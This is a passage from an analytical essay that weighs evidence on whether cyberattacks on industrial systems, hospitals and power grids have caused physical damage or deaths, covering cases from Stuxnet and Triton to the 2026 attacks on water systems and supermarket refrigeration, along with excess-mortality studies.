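The damage to the control devices also matters, although its extent is unclear. Ginter and colleagues write that the devices will never start again, but also that CERT Polska did not say whether they were beyond repair. Plants often run on equipment that is no longer made, and they keep only a few spares for ordinary failures. If an attack ruined most of a site's controllers at once, engineers might have to design, program and test a replacement system, which could take months. Crews ended Ukraine's 2015 blackout in hours because they could work the breakers by hand, but not every process can run that way.

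### The attacks of 2026

In July 2026 attackers targeted more than 100 water systems across the United States, by CISA's count (TechRadar, *CISA says over 100 US water systems were targeted in July 2026*). They changed passwords and network addresses on internet-accessible PLCs, which locked utilities out of their own equipment. Some utilities switched to manual operation and some told residents to boil their water, according to Lyngaas (2026), *Sweeping cyberattack on water systems in multiple states has officials on edge*.

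Utilities sometimes issue boil-water notices as a precaution when they cannot be sure that the water is safe, for instance after a loss of pressure, so a notice alone does not show that the water was poisoned. Some places were affected much less. In Alpena Township, Michigan, the attack on July 27 cut off remote monitoring, but water and sewer service continued safely, according to DysruptionHub's *Alpena Township, Michigan, restores water and sewer monitoring after cyberattack* (2026).

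*America's water systems are getting hacked amid security gaps* (CBS News) reports that the country has 152,000 public water systems, so the attackers reached roughly one in 1,500. *What we know so far about the hacking campaign* (Jones, 2026) reported that investigators suspected groups linked to Iran. The campaign is good evidence that attackers can interfere with many utilities at once, but much weaker evidence that they could poison anyone, because locking an operator out of a controller takes far less knowledge than making the water dangerous without anybody noticing.

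A small British power plant also went offline for four days in July. Stan (2026), in *Iran-linked hackers shut down a UK power plant for four days*, traces the claim of Iranian involvement to the Telegraph, and Zorz (2026), in *Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days*, treats it as a suspicion. The British government said the country's energy system was never at risk, according to a BBC report quoted in Slashdot's *Iran-linked Cyberattackers Shut Down a UK Power Plant for Four Days* (2026). This is plausible because grid operators plan for the sudden loss of much larger plants. The plant was offline for far longer than either Ukrainian blackout lasted, though hardly any customers would have noticed.

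The autumn attacks on supermarket refrigeration did more physical harm. Overnight on Sunday, October 11, hackers took over cooling systems in French stores and turned up the temperature. Refrigerators at about 150 Intermarché stores heated to 50°C for six hours, according to the chain's owner, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Fires started, food spoiled after hackers heat supermarket fridges in France*. Food spoiled, and Paris prosecutors indicated that the attack had also caused fires, as AFP's *French supermarket chains say cyberattack forced refrigerator shutdown* (2026) reported. The French government said the attack hit 700 stores, according to Associated Press' *Cyberattack targeting refrigeration systems hits 700 supermarkets, French government says* (2026). The finance minister said the country's food supply was not at risk.

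Three weeks later, early on November 2, suspected cyberattacks hit freezers in more than 50 stores in Belgium and smaller numbers in Sweden, Ireland, Estonia, the Netherlands and Luxembourg, according to Martin (2026) in *Second wave of suspected cyberattacks hits supermarket freezers across Europe*. A Swedish store manager told the broadcaster TV4 that hot air was blowing into his freezers and that his staff could not change the settings. One installation company found that the affected units needed physical modifications as well as new software.

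The head of one French chain called the October attack unprecedented (Martin, 2026, *Cyberattack disrupts refrigeration at hundreds of French supermarkets*). Its scale probably was unprecedented, but an equipment manufacturer had already described similar attacks on supermarket refrigeration in Russia, at the start of the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and at 40 stores in Israel.

Nobody had claimed responsibility by the day of the second wave, but two days later Okunytė (2026) reported in *Russian hackers claim responsibility for attacks on European refrigeration systems* that pro-Russian hackers had done so. The claim is weak evidence, because hacktivists can gain publicity by claiming attacks they didn't carry out. But it fits a wider pattern. According to Meduza's *Russia-linked hackers are exploiting poorly secured industrial systems* (2026), Bloomberg has linked Moscow-aligned groups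 to attacks on Western water facilities, factories and food companies that burst pipes, spoiled food and started fires. The Belgian cybersecurity agency told Martin that it was worried about attackers using AI but did not know whether these attackers had.

The refrigeration attacks are the hardest of the recent cases for skeptics to dismiss. A refrigerator's controls work much like the heated tank's, and the attackers used them to produce heat instead of cold at hundreds of sites in one night. Some of those sites caught fire. Unlike Stuxnet, the attacks did not require years of studying a single plant, because many stores use the same few models of equipment. But overheating a supermarket freezer is much less dangerous than overheating a chemical reactor. A fire in an occupied building could kill people, so the lack of confirmed injuries may be partly because most stores are nearly empty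 at night.

Counting by incident can also hide the scale of these attacks. A tally like Waterfall's might count attacks on 700 French stores as one event, or leave them out, because Ginter and colleagues include building automation but say they generally exclude retail chains. Attacks on many small sites could become much more common while the annual total barely changed.

### The cases on the ladder

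The table shows the most severe effect for which there is public evidence.

| Case | Main effect | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Maroochy, 2000 | Raw sewage spilled | Physical damage |
| Stuxnet, discovered 2010 | About 1,000 centrifuges replaced | Physical damage |
| German steelworks, disclosed 2014 | Blast furnace could not shut down normally | Physical damage |
| Ukraine, 2015 | 225,000 customers lost power | Disruption, with some control devices ruined |
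| Ukraine, 2016 | Part of Kyiv lost power | Disruption |
| Iranian steelworks, 2022 | Molten steel spilled, according to the attackers | Physical damage, disputed |
| Norwegian dam, 2025 | Extra water flowed down a river | Harmless release |
| Polish energy sites, 2025 | Control devices lost their software | Near miss, with possible damage to devices |
| US water systems, 2026 | Manual operation and boil-water notices | Disruption |
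| British power plant, 2026 | Four-day shutdown | Disruption |
| European refrigeration, 2026 | Spoiled food and fires | Physical damage |

Some of these placements are debatable. The ladder counts any escape of material as physical damage, which would put the Norwegian dam on the same rung as the German blast furnace, although the water did no harm. Attacks that disable control devices are also hard to place. A controller that will never start again is broken equipment, so the Polish attack may have caused physical damage without interrupting anyone's supply. The 2016 attack in Ukraine, by contrast, blacked out part of Kyiv but left the substation able to restart within about an hour.

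## Has a cyberattack ever killed anyone?

Cyberattacks have almost certainly killed hospital patients. In 2025 a London hospital trust found that a ransomware attack had contributed to a patient's death, and American data suggest that such attacks killed dozens of patients between 2016 and 2021. No investigation has publicly confirmed that a cyberattack killed anyone by interfering with an industrial process, although people have blamed hackers for several industrial disasters.

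In August 2020, James Andrew Lewis wrote for CSIS that "No one has ever died from a cyberattack". Two weeks later Joe Weiss, the control-system specialist who had commented on the Aurora video, replied in Control Global that control system cyber incidents had already caused more than 1,500 deaths. Weiss was mostly counting different events from the cyberattacks Lewis had in mind.

### What Weiss counts

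Weiss includes any accident caused or made worse by electronic communication between instruments and control systems, even if no one intended harm. He acknowledges that most of his cases were unintentional. His reply mentions three fatal American accidents, and official investigators blamed none of them on hackers.

In June 1999 a gasoline pipeline belonging to the Olympic Pipe Line Company burst in Bellingham, Washington. The fuel ran into a creek and caught fire, killing two ten-year-old boys and an 18-year-old. Federal investigators found that excavation work had damaged the pipe years earlier. On the day of the accident, the operators' computers stopped responding properly as pressure built in the pipeline. The investigators criticized the company for changing the database of a live control system without testing the changes offline. Weiss describes in *The need to identify control system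 incidents as being cyber-related* how he and Marshall Abrams of the research organization MITRE later examined the rupture and the Maroochy sewage attack.

A natural gas pipeline exploded under a neighborhood in San Bruno, California, in September 2010 and killed eight people. Electrical work at a control station had led to a rise in pressure, and a defective weld from 1956 broke. At the Texas City refinery in 2005, operators overfilled a tower while a faulty instrument showed the liquid level falling. The resulting explosion killed 15 workers and injured about 180 other people.

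These three accidents killed 26 people. Weiss also names a 2011 rail crash in China that killed 40, and it is the only fatal case in his reply that he calls malicious. The other deaths in his total come from incidents he does not list in the reply.

His total has also changed greatly. In Control Global's *Control system cyber incidents are real and damaging*, which accompanied a January 2022 magazine article, Weiss still counted just over 1,500 deaths from almost 12 million incidents. By November 2022, a speaker's abstract from the Energy Academic Group (2022), part of the US Naval Postgraduate School, gave more than 34,000 deaths from more than 11 million incidents. The death count grew more than twentyfold while the incident count hardly changed, which suggests that he changed what he was counting, not that many new disasters had occurred.

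The later figures rely on a very broad definition of "cyberattack". Energy Central's *More than 17 million control system cyber incidents are hidden* counts most incidents as "engineering-based cyberattacks", including the diesel cars that manufacturers programmed to cheat on emissions tests. The programming was deliberate and the extra pollution probably did shorten lives, but nobody broke into the cars. Volkswagen alone sold about 11 million of them, so if Weiss counts each car separately, that one fraud could account for most of his incidents. In Control Global's *Why do cybersecurity organizations refuse to identify control system cyber incidents?*, he treats the two Boeing 737 Max crashes, which killed 346 people, as unintentional incidents because a faulty sensor reading had triggered flawed flight software.

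Weiss reasonably groups these cases together, because an engineer who wants to prevent explosions should care about a false sensor reading whatever caused it. He also argues that plants without suitable forensic tools cannot rule out sabotage. But his total does not refute Lewis, who was writing about attacks. Weiss himself once drew much the same distinction in a headline, writing *Viruses or worms haven't killed anyone or destroyed equipment* and adding that control system cyber incidents had.

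The accidents show that wrong readings, frozen screens and badly timed valve movements can contribute to deaths, and Texas City shows that the number of casualties can pass 50. But much else had to go wrong too. An excavator had gouged the Olympic pipeline, and San Bruno had a bad weld that went unnoticed for half a century. An intruder who caused the same rise in pressure in a sound pipe might only have caused a shutdown. However, an attacker can cause several faults at once, without waiting for them to coincide by chance, and can keep trying.

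### Disasters blamed on hackers

The oldest alleged case is an explosion on a Siberian gas pipeline in 1982. Thomas Reed, a former US Air Force secretary, wrote in his 2004 memoir, *At the Abyss*, that the CIA had let Soviet agents steal control software with a hidden flaw, which later made pumps and valves raise the pressure until the pipeline blew up. He called the result the most monumental non-nuclear explosion ever seen from space.

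Nobody has produced good evidence for the story. An account of the wider sabotage program, published by the CIA in the 1990s, mentions flawed turbines on a gas pipeline but no explosion. A former KGB officer from the region recalled only a smaller blast that year, which he blamed on poor construction. Even if Reed was right, the case would not contradict Lewis's claim about deaths, because Reed wrote that the explosion caused no casualties.

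In August 2008 an explosion hit the Baku–Tbilisi–Ceyhan oil pipeline in eastern Turkey, a few days before Russia and Georgia went to war. Turkish officials blamed a malfunction, and the Kurdish militant group PKK said it had carried out the attack. In 2014 Bloomberg reported, citing anonymous people familiar with the investigation, that hackers had got in through the pipeline's security cameras, disabled alarms and raised the pressure. In 2015 the German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* reported, citing internal documents, that the cameras had not been in place at the time of the explosion. An ordinary bomb is a simpler explanation, and the PKK had attacked pipelines before. No deaths were reported in this case either.

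The Chinese rail crash is a more serious candidate because people certainly died. On July 23, 2011, a high-speed train ran into the back of another that had stopped on a viaduct near Wenzhou. Forty people died and, by Weiss's figures, more than 190 were injured. If hackers had caused the crash, it would probably count as a mass-casualty industrial cyberattack, since only a dozen or so of the injuries would have to be serious to bring the total above 50.

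Replying to Lewis, Weiss states that the crash was "a malicious cyberattack on the signaling system", but gives no evidence. The Chinese government's inquiry concluded instead, in December 2011, that lightning had damaged badly designed signaling equipment, which then showed the track as clear when a train was standing on it. The inquiry also criticized the railway's managers and how the railway responded to the failure, and held 54 officials responsible.

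Without evidence of an intrusion, the official explanation is much more likely than a cyberattack. The inquiry was not independent of the government, and many Chinese people distrusted the railway ministry's handling of the crash. But a government that wanted to protect its reputation would have had more reason to blame a saboteur than its own equipment and officials.

### Deaths in hospitals

Less than a month after Lewis published his claim, a death in Germany seemed to disprove it. On September 10, 2020, ransomware disabled computers at Düsseldorf University Hospital, which stopped accepting emergency patients. An ambulance carrying a 78-year-old woman had to go to Wuppertal instead, delaying her treatment by about an hour, and she died the next night. The attackers had apparently hit the hospital by mistake, and when police told them, they sent a decryption key.

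In *Documented Death from a Ransomware Attack*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2020) thought that a woman's death after a ransomware attack on a German hospital was the first documented death from a cyberattack. He noted that WannaCry, a ransomware outbreak in 2017, had forced British hospitals to redirect patients without any documented deaths. German prosecutors opened a negligent homicide investigation into the woman's death but closed it two months later. TechTarget's *Potential ransomware-related death still under investigation* quotes one of them as saying that "a causal link between the hacking attack and the death could not be established". *German hospital ransomware attack (2020)*, a case summary from the NATO-accredited research center CCDCOE, reports that investigators concluded she was so ill that she would probably have died anyway.

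That finding reflects a demanding legal test. Prosecutors had to show that a particular patient would have lived if the ambulance had arrived an hour earlier, which is hard to do when the patient was already gravely ill. A delay might kill one in ten such patients without anyone being able to identify which deaths it caused.

An earlier case involved a healthier patient. Nicko Silar was born at Springhill Medical Center in Mobile, Alabama, on July 17, 2019, during a ransomware attack that kept the hospital's computers offline for eight days. The umbilical cord was around her neck, and she suffered severe brain damage. She died nine months later. Her mother, Teiranni Kidd, sued the hospital, alleging that it had not told her about the attack.

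According to the lawsuit, staff at the nurses' station could not see the fetal monitor's readings, which were recorded only on paper at the bedside. The suit alleged that fewer people than usual were therefore watching for signs of trouble, and that staff failed to carry out tests that would have revealed the problem. The hospital denied any wrongdoing (The HIPAA Journal, *Lawsuit Alleges Ransomware Attack Resulted in Hospital Baby Death*). The two sides settled in April 2024, but the mother's lawyers soon complained that the hospital had not paid (McGee, 2024, *Hospital Allegedly Skirting Ransomware Death Suit Settlement*). Because the case was settled, no court decided whether the attack had caused the death.

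The clearest individual case is from London. In June 2024 ransomware hit Synnovis, which runs blood tests for several of the city's hospitals. A year later King's College Hospital NHS Foundation Trust said that a patient had died unexpectedly during the attack, and that its investigation had found that a long wait for a blood test result contributed to the death. Claims Journal's *Cyberattack on UK Health Firm Contributed to Patient Death* (2025) calls this the first known case in which health officials publicly confirmed that a cyberattack had caused or contributed to a death.

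"Contributing factor" is a weaker finding than "cause", and the trust did not say that the patient would otherwise have survived. But the trust had no obvious reason to exaggerate, and doctors routinely recognize more than one cause of death. If the finding is correct, Lewis's sentence is false as written.

A cyberattack may also kill without disrupting any treatment. A hacker stole therapy notes from the Finnish company Vastaamo, an attack that ranks only as data theft on the ladder of outcomes. The hacker then blackmailed the company's patients, and one of them died by suicide. *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* (Straw, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) includes the case in its review and describes the blackmail as a contributing factor.

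Cyberattacks continue to force hospitals to turn patients away. In October 2026, an attack led the University of New Mexico Health System to divert ambulances and cancel appointments at more than 30 clinics, according to SecurityWeek's *Cybersecurity Issue Forces a Major New Mexico Hospital to Divert Patients* (2026).

### Counting deaths that nobody can name

Statistics can reveal that cyberattacks caused deaths even when investigators can't prove it for any single patient. In *Hacked to Pieces?*, Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay (2026) looked for such deaths in the records of Medicare, the US government health insurance that mainly covers people aged 65 and over. They had compiled a list of 374 ransomware attacks on American health-care providers from 2016 to 2021, of which 74 hit a total of 163 hospitals.

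Comparing death rates before and during an attack would be misleading, because patients still in the hospital on a given day tend to be sicker than those already sent home. Even at hospitals that had not been hacked, patients who were in bed on the date of an attack elsewhere were about 2.8 percentage points more likely to die in the hospital than patients discharged in the previous five weeks.

The researchers therefore measured that gap at the attacked hospitals and at similar hospitals in other parts of the same state, then subtracted one from the other, a method called difference-in-differences. They also adjusted for age, chronic illness, intensive care and other differences between patients. Hospitals don't know when an attack is coming, so they can't send their sickest patients elsewhere beforehand. The remaining difference is therefore probably an effect of the attack.

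The attacks raised the risk of dying in the hospital by 1.27 percentage points, roughly a third of the average risk of about 3.7%. This estimate is compatible with a true increase of about 0.4 to 2.1 points. When Neprash and colleagues used hospitals that were attacked later as the comparison group, the increase was 1.40 points.

The attacks killed an estimated 69 to 76 Medicare patients over the six years, or about one a month, according to Straw and colleagues' summary of the study. The total is more than 50, but it works out to only about one death per attack, so this was not a mass-casualty event. Some of these patients probably died before Lewis wrote that nobody had ever been killed by a cyberattack, although the attacks were concentrated in 2020 and 2021.

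The estimate is uncertain, partly because two large attacks on hospital chains account for a good part of the data. Without them, the estimated increase is nearly as big, at 1.15 points, but is no longer statistically significant by the usual standard. In an earlier draft, McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay estimated an increase of only 0.77 points in their main comparison, and that was not quite significant either.

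The same draft found no similar rise in deaths within 30 days of discharge, or in readmissions. The attacks may have hastened the deaths of some patients who were already close to death. Or the chaos may have delayed patients' transfer to a hospice or nursing home, so that they died in the hospital instead, without any increase in the total number of deaths. But the more severe attacks seem to have done more harm, as one would expect if the effect is real. In the 31 attacks that led hospitals to divert ambulances or delay scheduled care, in-hospital deaths rose by between 1.28 and 1.87 points.

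The estimate may also be too low. It leaves out younger patients, older people with private Medicare plans, and anyone who died because an ambulance had to drive farther. Neprash and colleagues found no increase in deaths among patients already admitted to neighboring hospitals, but emergency patients may have fared worse. Straw and colleagues describe a study of hospitals near one that had been attacked. Among patients whose hearts had stopped outside a hospital, the share who survived with good brain function fell from 40% to 4.5% during the attack. The drop is alarming, but 4.5% is about one patient in 22, and a study of a single attack can't include many such patients.

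Straw and colleagues searched for further evidence in 59 published studies and in Reddit posts. On Reddit, some hospital workers described deaths that happened when they could not page a doctor or get through an electronic door, and others said they had been discouraged from reporting problems. Anonymous posts are poor evidence that any particular death occurred, but if staff don't report deaths because they fear for their jobs, the official count will be too low.

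### Deaths in blackouts

Deaths from power cuts raise the same counting problem. Lewis says nobody died in the August 2003 blackout. If he is wrong, he also underestimates the harm from a cyberattack that caused a similar blackout.

The epidemiologists G. Brooke Anderson and Michelle Bell found about 90 more deaths in New York City during the blackout than expected for that time of year, an increase of 28%, according to a summary in *Health Effects of Coastal Storms and Flooding in Urban Areas*. Deaths from accidents more than doubled, but disease caused most of the additional deaths. Likely reasons include longer waits for ambulances, closed pharmacies, and frail people having to climb stairs because the elevators had stopped. Rescuers had to free people from about 800 elevators, according to *Heat-related mortality and ambulance transport after a power outage*.

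Lewis's statement is therefore very probably false. The mistake is understandable, because a death certificate that lists a heart attack as the cause does not record the elevator's role.

Researchers call this an estimate of excess deaths. They use data from past years to predict how many people would have died without the event, allowing for the season, the weather and long-term trends, and subtract that number from the deaths that occurred. The method picks up deaths that nobody connected with the blackout. But it cannot identify the victims, and because the number of deaths varies from day to day anyway, it easily misses small effects.

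A blackout hit Spain and Portugal on April 28, 2025, leaving most places without electricity for about ten hours. Investigators attributed it to problems with controlling voltage, not to a cyberattack. Officials confirmed seven deaths in Spain and one in Portugal. Half of the deaths were linked to makeshift sources of light, heat or power, such as generators that gave off carbon monoxide.

In *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout*, Konstantinoudis and Riou (2026) estimated a much higher toll. They trained statistical models on deaths from 2010 to 2024, checked the predictions against other weeks in early 2025, and applied the best model to the week of the blackout. Spain had 167 more deaths than expected (plausible range 28 to 300) on the day of the blackout and the next two days. Women over 84 accounted for more than half of the increase. Portugal had no clear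 increase.

Over the whole week, Konstantinoudis and Riou's estimate of Spain's excess deaths fell to 72, with a range from 202 fewer deaths than expected to 319 more. They suggest that some very frail people may have died only a few days earlier than they otherwise would have, an effect known as mortality displacement. A longer window also includes more days with the power on, which add noise. *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage* (García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues, 2025), from Spain's national epidemiology center, had already given a similar estimate of 147 excess deaths over three days, but with a range that included zero. The two studies agree fairly well on the size of the toll but less well on who died, since the earlier one found the clearest effect in people aged 65 to 84, not in the oldest group.

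Longer outages in bad weather are more dangerous. In February 2021, a severe winter storm in Texas froze power plants and gas equipment, and more than 4.5 million homes lost electricity, some for days. The state health department eventually attributed 246 deaths to the storm, most of them from the cold. A BuzzFeed News analysis of excess deaths estimated about 700, with a range of roughly 430 to 980. Some of those people would have died in the storm even with the power on, so neither figure counts only deaths caused by the blackout.

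*Association of Power Outage With Mortality and Hospitalizations*, a study of Florida nursing home residents after Hurricane Irma in 2017, separates the two better. It found that losing power was associated with roughly 25% higher mortality within seven days and about 10% higher within 30 days. The higher mortality at 30 days suggests that some of the residents who died would otherwise have lived more than a few days longer. But the study that mentions the New York elevators, which examined an outage around Tokyo, found little effect on deaths.

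By these figures, if hackers had caused the New York or Spanish blackout, the attack would probably have killed more than 50 people, although officials in Spain could name only seven victims. An attack on a power grid could therefore pass the mass-casualty threshold without causing an explosion, and researchers might need months to show that it had. The attack would have to black out tens of millions of people for most of a day, or fewer people for longer, which no cyberattack has done.

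The blackouts that hackers caused in Ukraine were far smaller. The one in 2015 affected perhaps half a million people. At the death rate seen in Spain, about two of them would have died, and at the New York rate, about six. Both figures are probably too high for such a short outage, and no statistical method could distinguish so few deaths from the ordinary ones. The absence of confirmed deaths in Ukraine is good evidence that the attack did not kill hundreds of people, but we can't infer from it that nobody died.

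Lewis's sentence holds only in a much narrower form: no publicly confirmed cyberattack has killed anyone by making an industrial process injure the people in or around it. This excludes deaths from delayed hospital treatment and any deaths the Ukrainian blackouts may have caused. It also doesn't cover the attackers' intent, and at least one group, the one behind Triton, interfered with equipment whose only purpose was to keep people alive.

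## How close have attackers come to killing people at a plant?

The closest publicly known case dates from 2017, when intruders got into the safety instrumented system (SIS) of a Saudi petrochemical plant and tried to change how it worked. Their malware, Triton, triggered a shutdown instead, and nobody was hurt. Public evidence doesn't establish whether they were trying to cause an explosion. People who warn of deadly attacks also cite two reported attempts to tamper with water supplies, one in Israel and one in Florida. The evidence for these is much weaker, and the Florida case may not have been an attack.

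### Two shutdowns at Petro Rabigh

Petro Rabigh is a 3,000-acre refining and chemical complex on the Red Sea, founded by Saudi Aramco and Sumitomo Chemical of Japan. One Saturday in June 2017, a safety controller stopped part of the plant for no obvious reason. The company called in specialists from Schneider Electric, the French firm that made the controller. They tested it on site, took it back to their lab and found nothing very unusual, so the plant restarted with intruders still in its network. Analysts consider this a missed opportunity to catch them, according to E&E News, which gives the fullest account of the case.

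At 7:43 p.m. on August 4, two emergency shutdown systems took part of the complex offline. Engineers on the weekend shift saw nothing wrong on their screens or in the plant. This time the company searched more widely and found suspicious traffic between its office network and the workstations used for plant equipment. A team from Saudi Aramco then discovered the malware, which had infected at least six safety controllers. At first nobody could rule out that an insider had been involved.

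When the intruders realized that the company had noticed them, they tried to delete their tools. They also tried to keep their access by intercepting the login codes that the company had introduced to keep them out. Aramco's team could not get rid of them, so Petro Rabigh hired the American security firm FireEye. The plant was down for more than a week, though a Saudi financial news site reported a "brief outage".

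FireEye made the attack public in December 2017 without naming the plant. According to *TRISIS*, a summary by the American security firm Dragos, Triton was the fifth known piece of malware built for industrial controls and the first to target an SIS directly.

### The Moscow institute

In October 2018 FireEye linked the intrusion to the Central Scientific Research Institute of Chemistry and Mechanics, a Russian government institute in Moscow. Iran had been the first suspect because it is a rival of Saudi Arabia and hackers whom security firms associate with its government had probed Petro Rabigh's networks.

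FireEye had traced much of the group's activity to an internet address at the institute, and one of the group's tools contained an unusual nickname that also appeared on a Russian social media site. Someone had also used an address at the institute to read public reports about Triton. That last clue is weak because the institute said it did defensive research on threats to infrastructure, and such research would be an innocent reason to read the reports. FireEye had "high confidence" in the link but acknowledged having no specific evidence that the institute had built Triton.

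The American and British governments later blamed the institute too. The US Treasury sanctioned the institute on October 23, 2020, calling it "connected to the destructive Triton malware", according to RFE/RL's *U.S. Puts Sanctions On Russian Research Institution Tied to Malware*. Britain sanctioned it on March 24, 2022. The same day, American prosecutors unsealed an indictment of Evgeny Gladkikh, a programmer at the institute, and later that month the Treasury sanctioned him and two of the institute's leaders, according to CyberScoop's *Treasury sanctions Russian research center blamed for Trisis malware*.

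The U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* summarizes the case against Gladkikh. He is charged with conspiring to damage an energy facility and with attempting to do so, each of which carries a maximum sentence of 20 years, and with conspiring to commit computer fraud. The indictment also alleges that between February and July 2018 he and others researched similar refineries in the United States, then tried and failed to hack the company that owned them. These allegations have not been proven in court.

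### What did the intruders want?

The most alarming interpretation is that the attackers were trying to blow up the plant. *A Cyberattack in Saudi Arabia Had a Deadly Goal* (2018), a New York Times article that draws on more than a dozen people who had looked into the attack, reports that all the investigators thought it was most likely meant to cause a lethal explosion, and that only a mistake in the attackers' code had prevented one. The British sanctions notice also refers to evidence that the shutdown was accidental. It says that the institute was attempting to cause "a highly dangerous physical consequence", possibly including an explosion.

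Others dropped some of the uncertainty when they repeated the story. The Times wrote "most likely", but SecurityWeek left that out of its headline, *Hackers Tried to Cause Saudi Petrochemical Plant Blast*. Joe Weiss, a control-system specialist, wrote in Control Global in 2020 that the attack "was meant to blow the plant up and kill people".

Another possibility is that the intruders were prepositioning in the safety system so that they could cause an accident later. SecurityWeek's *New “Triton” ICS Malware Used in Critical Infrastructure Attack* quotes FireEye as saying in 2017 that such intrusions "may be preparation for a contingency". Sources told E&E News that the attackers had not meant to trip the controllers and were waiting for the right moment to strike.

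The intruders' efforts to stay hidden and keep their access fit this explanation well, as does their behavior at a second facility. According to FireEye's findings, summarized by CERT-EU (2019), the computer emergency team of the EU's institutions, the same group had been in that facility's networks for almost a year before it reached the workstation used to program the SIS. The Justice Department's wording also points to later use. It says that the techniques were designed to "enable future physical damage with potentially catastrophic effects" and gave the conspirators the ability to hurt people, but not that they had planned an explosion for August 2017.

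The intruders may also have been practicing, or trying to establish a foothold without having decided what to do with it. Some observers suggested to E&E News that Petro Rabigh was a convenient place for Russian hackers to gain experience before attacking their real targets. SecurityWeek reports that the attackers had not used all of Triton's capabilities. Practicing on the safety system of a working plant would have been extremely reckless.

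The attackers probably didn't just want to stop production. Dragos' *TRISIS Malware* (2017) considered a shutdown the most likely result of an attack on an SIS, because it takes much less knowledge than causing damage. But the attackers had already caused a shutdown in June and carried on. FireEye thought their persistence suggested that they wanted more than a shutdown, according to TechTarget's *Triton framework used in industrial control attacks*.

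The best evidence of the attackers' purpose would be the replacement instructions they intended for the safety controllers. Dragos did not have those files when it wrote its report, and said it did not know how Triton would have affected safety at the plant.

The Times reported that the goal was an explosion before suspicion shifted from Iran to Russia. It had considered which countries were capable of the attack and concluded that only Iran had a motive. Russia's relations with Saudi Arabia were improving, and King Salman visited Moscow two months after investigators found the malware. Russia therefore had little reason to want a deadly explosion that summer, though a hidden capability would have been useful in a future crisis. But the British government knew this when it published its notice, and it still described an attempt to cause something highly dangerous. The evidence best fits preparation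 for later use, but it doesn't rule out an attempted explosion.

### What an explosion would still have required

Disabling an SIS does not cause an accident by itself. If someone disabled the one on the heated tank, the tank would keep working normally until something else pushed the temperature or pressure too high. According to an extract from a press report, reposted by InfoSec News, the intruders would also have needed other software to make the plant's equipment malfunction. Even then, mechanical safeguards such as relief valves might have limited the damage.

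The intruders may already have had the access they needed. E&E News reports that investigators took the breach of the safety system as a sign that the attackers had also breached the ordinary controls. It is much less clear whether they had enough process comprehension, or knowledge of how this plant behaved physically. Dragos wrote that they would have had to know where removing the safety system's protection would lead to damage that no mechanical safeguard would prevent. It doubted that anyone could learn this just by spying on a network.

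The investigators who spoke to the Times agreed that causing an explosion takes detailed knowledge of a plant's layout, but they seem to have assumed that the attackers had it. E&E News credits the attackers with "deep knowledge of their target's systems", which might refer only to the computers. The claim that only a coding mistake prevented an explosion is therefore too strong. If the code had worked, the plant might have kept running with weakened protection, and the attackers might or might not have known how to exploit that.

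An explosion at Petro Rabigh could have caused mass casualties. Julian Gutmanis, who sources say led Aramco's investigation, said the worst case included explosions and a release of toxic hydrogen sulfide. E&E News compares the danger to the 2005 explosion at the Texas City refinery. According to The Washington Times (2017), Robert Lee, the head of Dragos, said an attack of this kind could cause "dozens of deaths", depending on the process. The number of deaths would also have depended on how many people were nearby, and there were probably fewer than usual on a weekend evening.

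Lee later told a congressional committee that Triton was the first malware "to ever specifically target human life", in testimony published by the National Security Archive. His firm had been more careful in its report, writing that compromising the security of an SIS "does not necessarily compromise the safety of the system". An SIS protects expensive equipment as well as workers, so someone who tampers with one may want to wreck machinery rather than kill anyone, though the workers would be in danger either way.

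### Chlorine in Israel

Weiss used the Israeli case to answer James Andrew Lewis, the skeptic at CSIS. Lewis had argued that poisoning a water supply is difficult because treatment plants limit the release of chemicals and rivers dilute them. Weiss replied that on April 24, 2020, the Iranian government began a campaign of cyberattacks to put too much chlorine into Israel's agricultural irrigation systems, and that Israeli defenses stopped it.

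Israeli officials acknowledged an attempted attack on water facilities that spring and said it had not harmed the water supply. Iran denied involvement. Weiss's article gives no evidence for the more specific claim about chlorine, or for Iran's role. He also calls the targets irrigation systems in one place and water treatment facilities in another. This matters because too much chlorine in irrigation water would mainly threaten crops, while in drinking water it could harm people directly. Weiss describes the attack as an attempt "to poison crop production and perhaps worse".

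Even if he is right about the attackers' aim, the case provides little evidence about whether they could have poisoned anyone. If the defenses stopped them at the computers, the attack never tested the limits on chemicals that Lewis was relying on. Weiss's other example, a 2014 chemical leak into a West Virginia river, was an accident. It left about 300,000 people without usable tap water, which is better evidence that contamination can deprive a city of water than that it can cause mass deaths.

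### The poisoning that may not have happened

On February 8, 2021, officials in Oldsmar, a small city near Tampa, Florida, announced that someone had remotely gained access to the controls of the city's water treatment plant. The intruder had apparently raised the amount of sodium hydroxide, or lye, far above normal. Water plants add small amounts of lye to make water less acidic, but a high concentration can burn people. An operator noticed the change and immediately reversed it. The local sheriff, Bob Gualtieri, said someone was clearly trying to harm others (Connecticut Public, 2021).

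The same officials said the public had never been in danger. Al Braithwaite, the city manager, said in ASCE's *Cyberattack on Florida water treatment facility should prompt security assessments* (2021) that if the operator had missed the change, alarms would have detected it in time for staff to correct it. The water would also have taken more than a day to reach customers. The event still made news around the world, and federal agencies issued a joint warning to water utilities.

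Two years later Braithwaite told a conference that there had been no hack. He said an employee had clicked the wrong buttons and then told his superiors. Braithwaite called it a "non-event" that was over in two minutes, according to Route Fifty's *Florida city water cyber incident allegedly caused by employee error* (2023). WUSF (2023) reported that people had praised the same employee as a hero for catching the intruder.

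In its first public conclusion, the FBI then said it "was not able to confirm" that a "targeted cyber intrusion" had started the incident. WUSF paraphrased this as finding no evidence of an attack, which is a stronger claim than the FBI made. Bay News 9's *Cyberattack on Oldsmar's water supply never happened, official says* (2023) reported that the bureau would not say when it had finished investigating and that the sheriff's office said its case was still open. An employee's mistake is now the more likely explanation, partly because investigators had not publicly identified a hacker after two years. But Braithwaite's account does not prove it, and he gave that account publicly only long after the event.

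Oldsmar shows why the first report of a near miss should not be taken as fact. The sheriff announced a motive before anyone had identified an intruder. Anyone who counted Oldsmar as an attempted mass poisoning in 2021 would probably have to stop counting it now. It would still be evidence that an operator could enter a dangerous dose, which is a safety problem whoever enters it.

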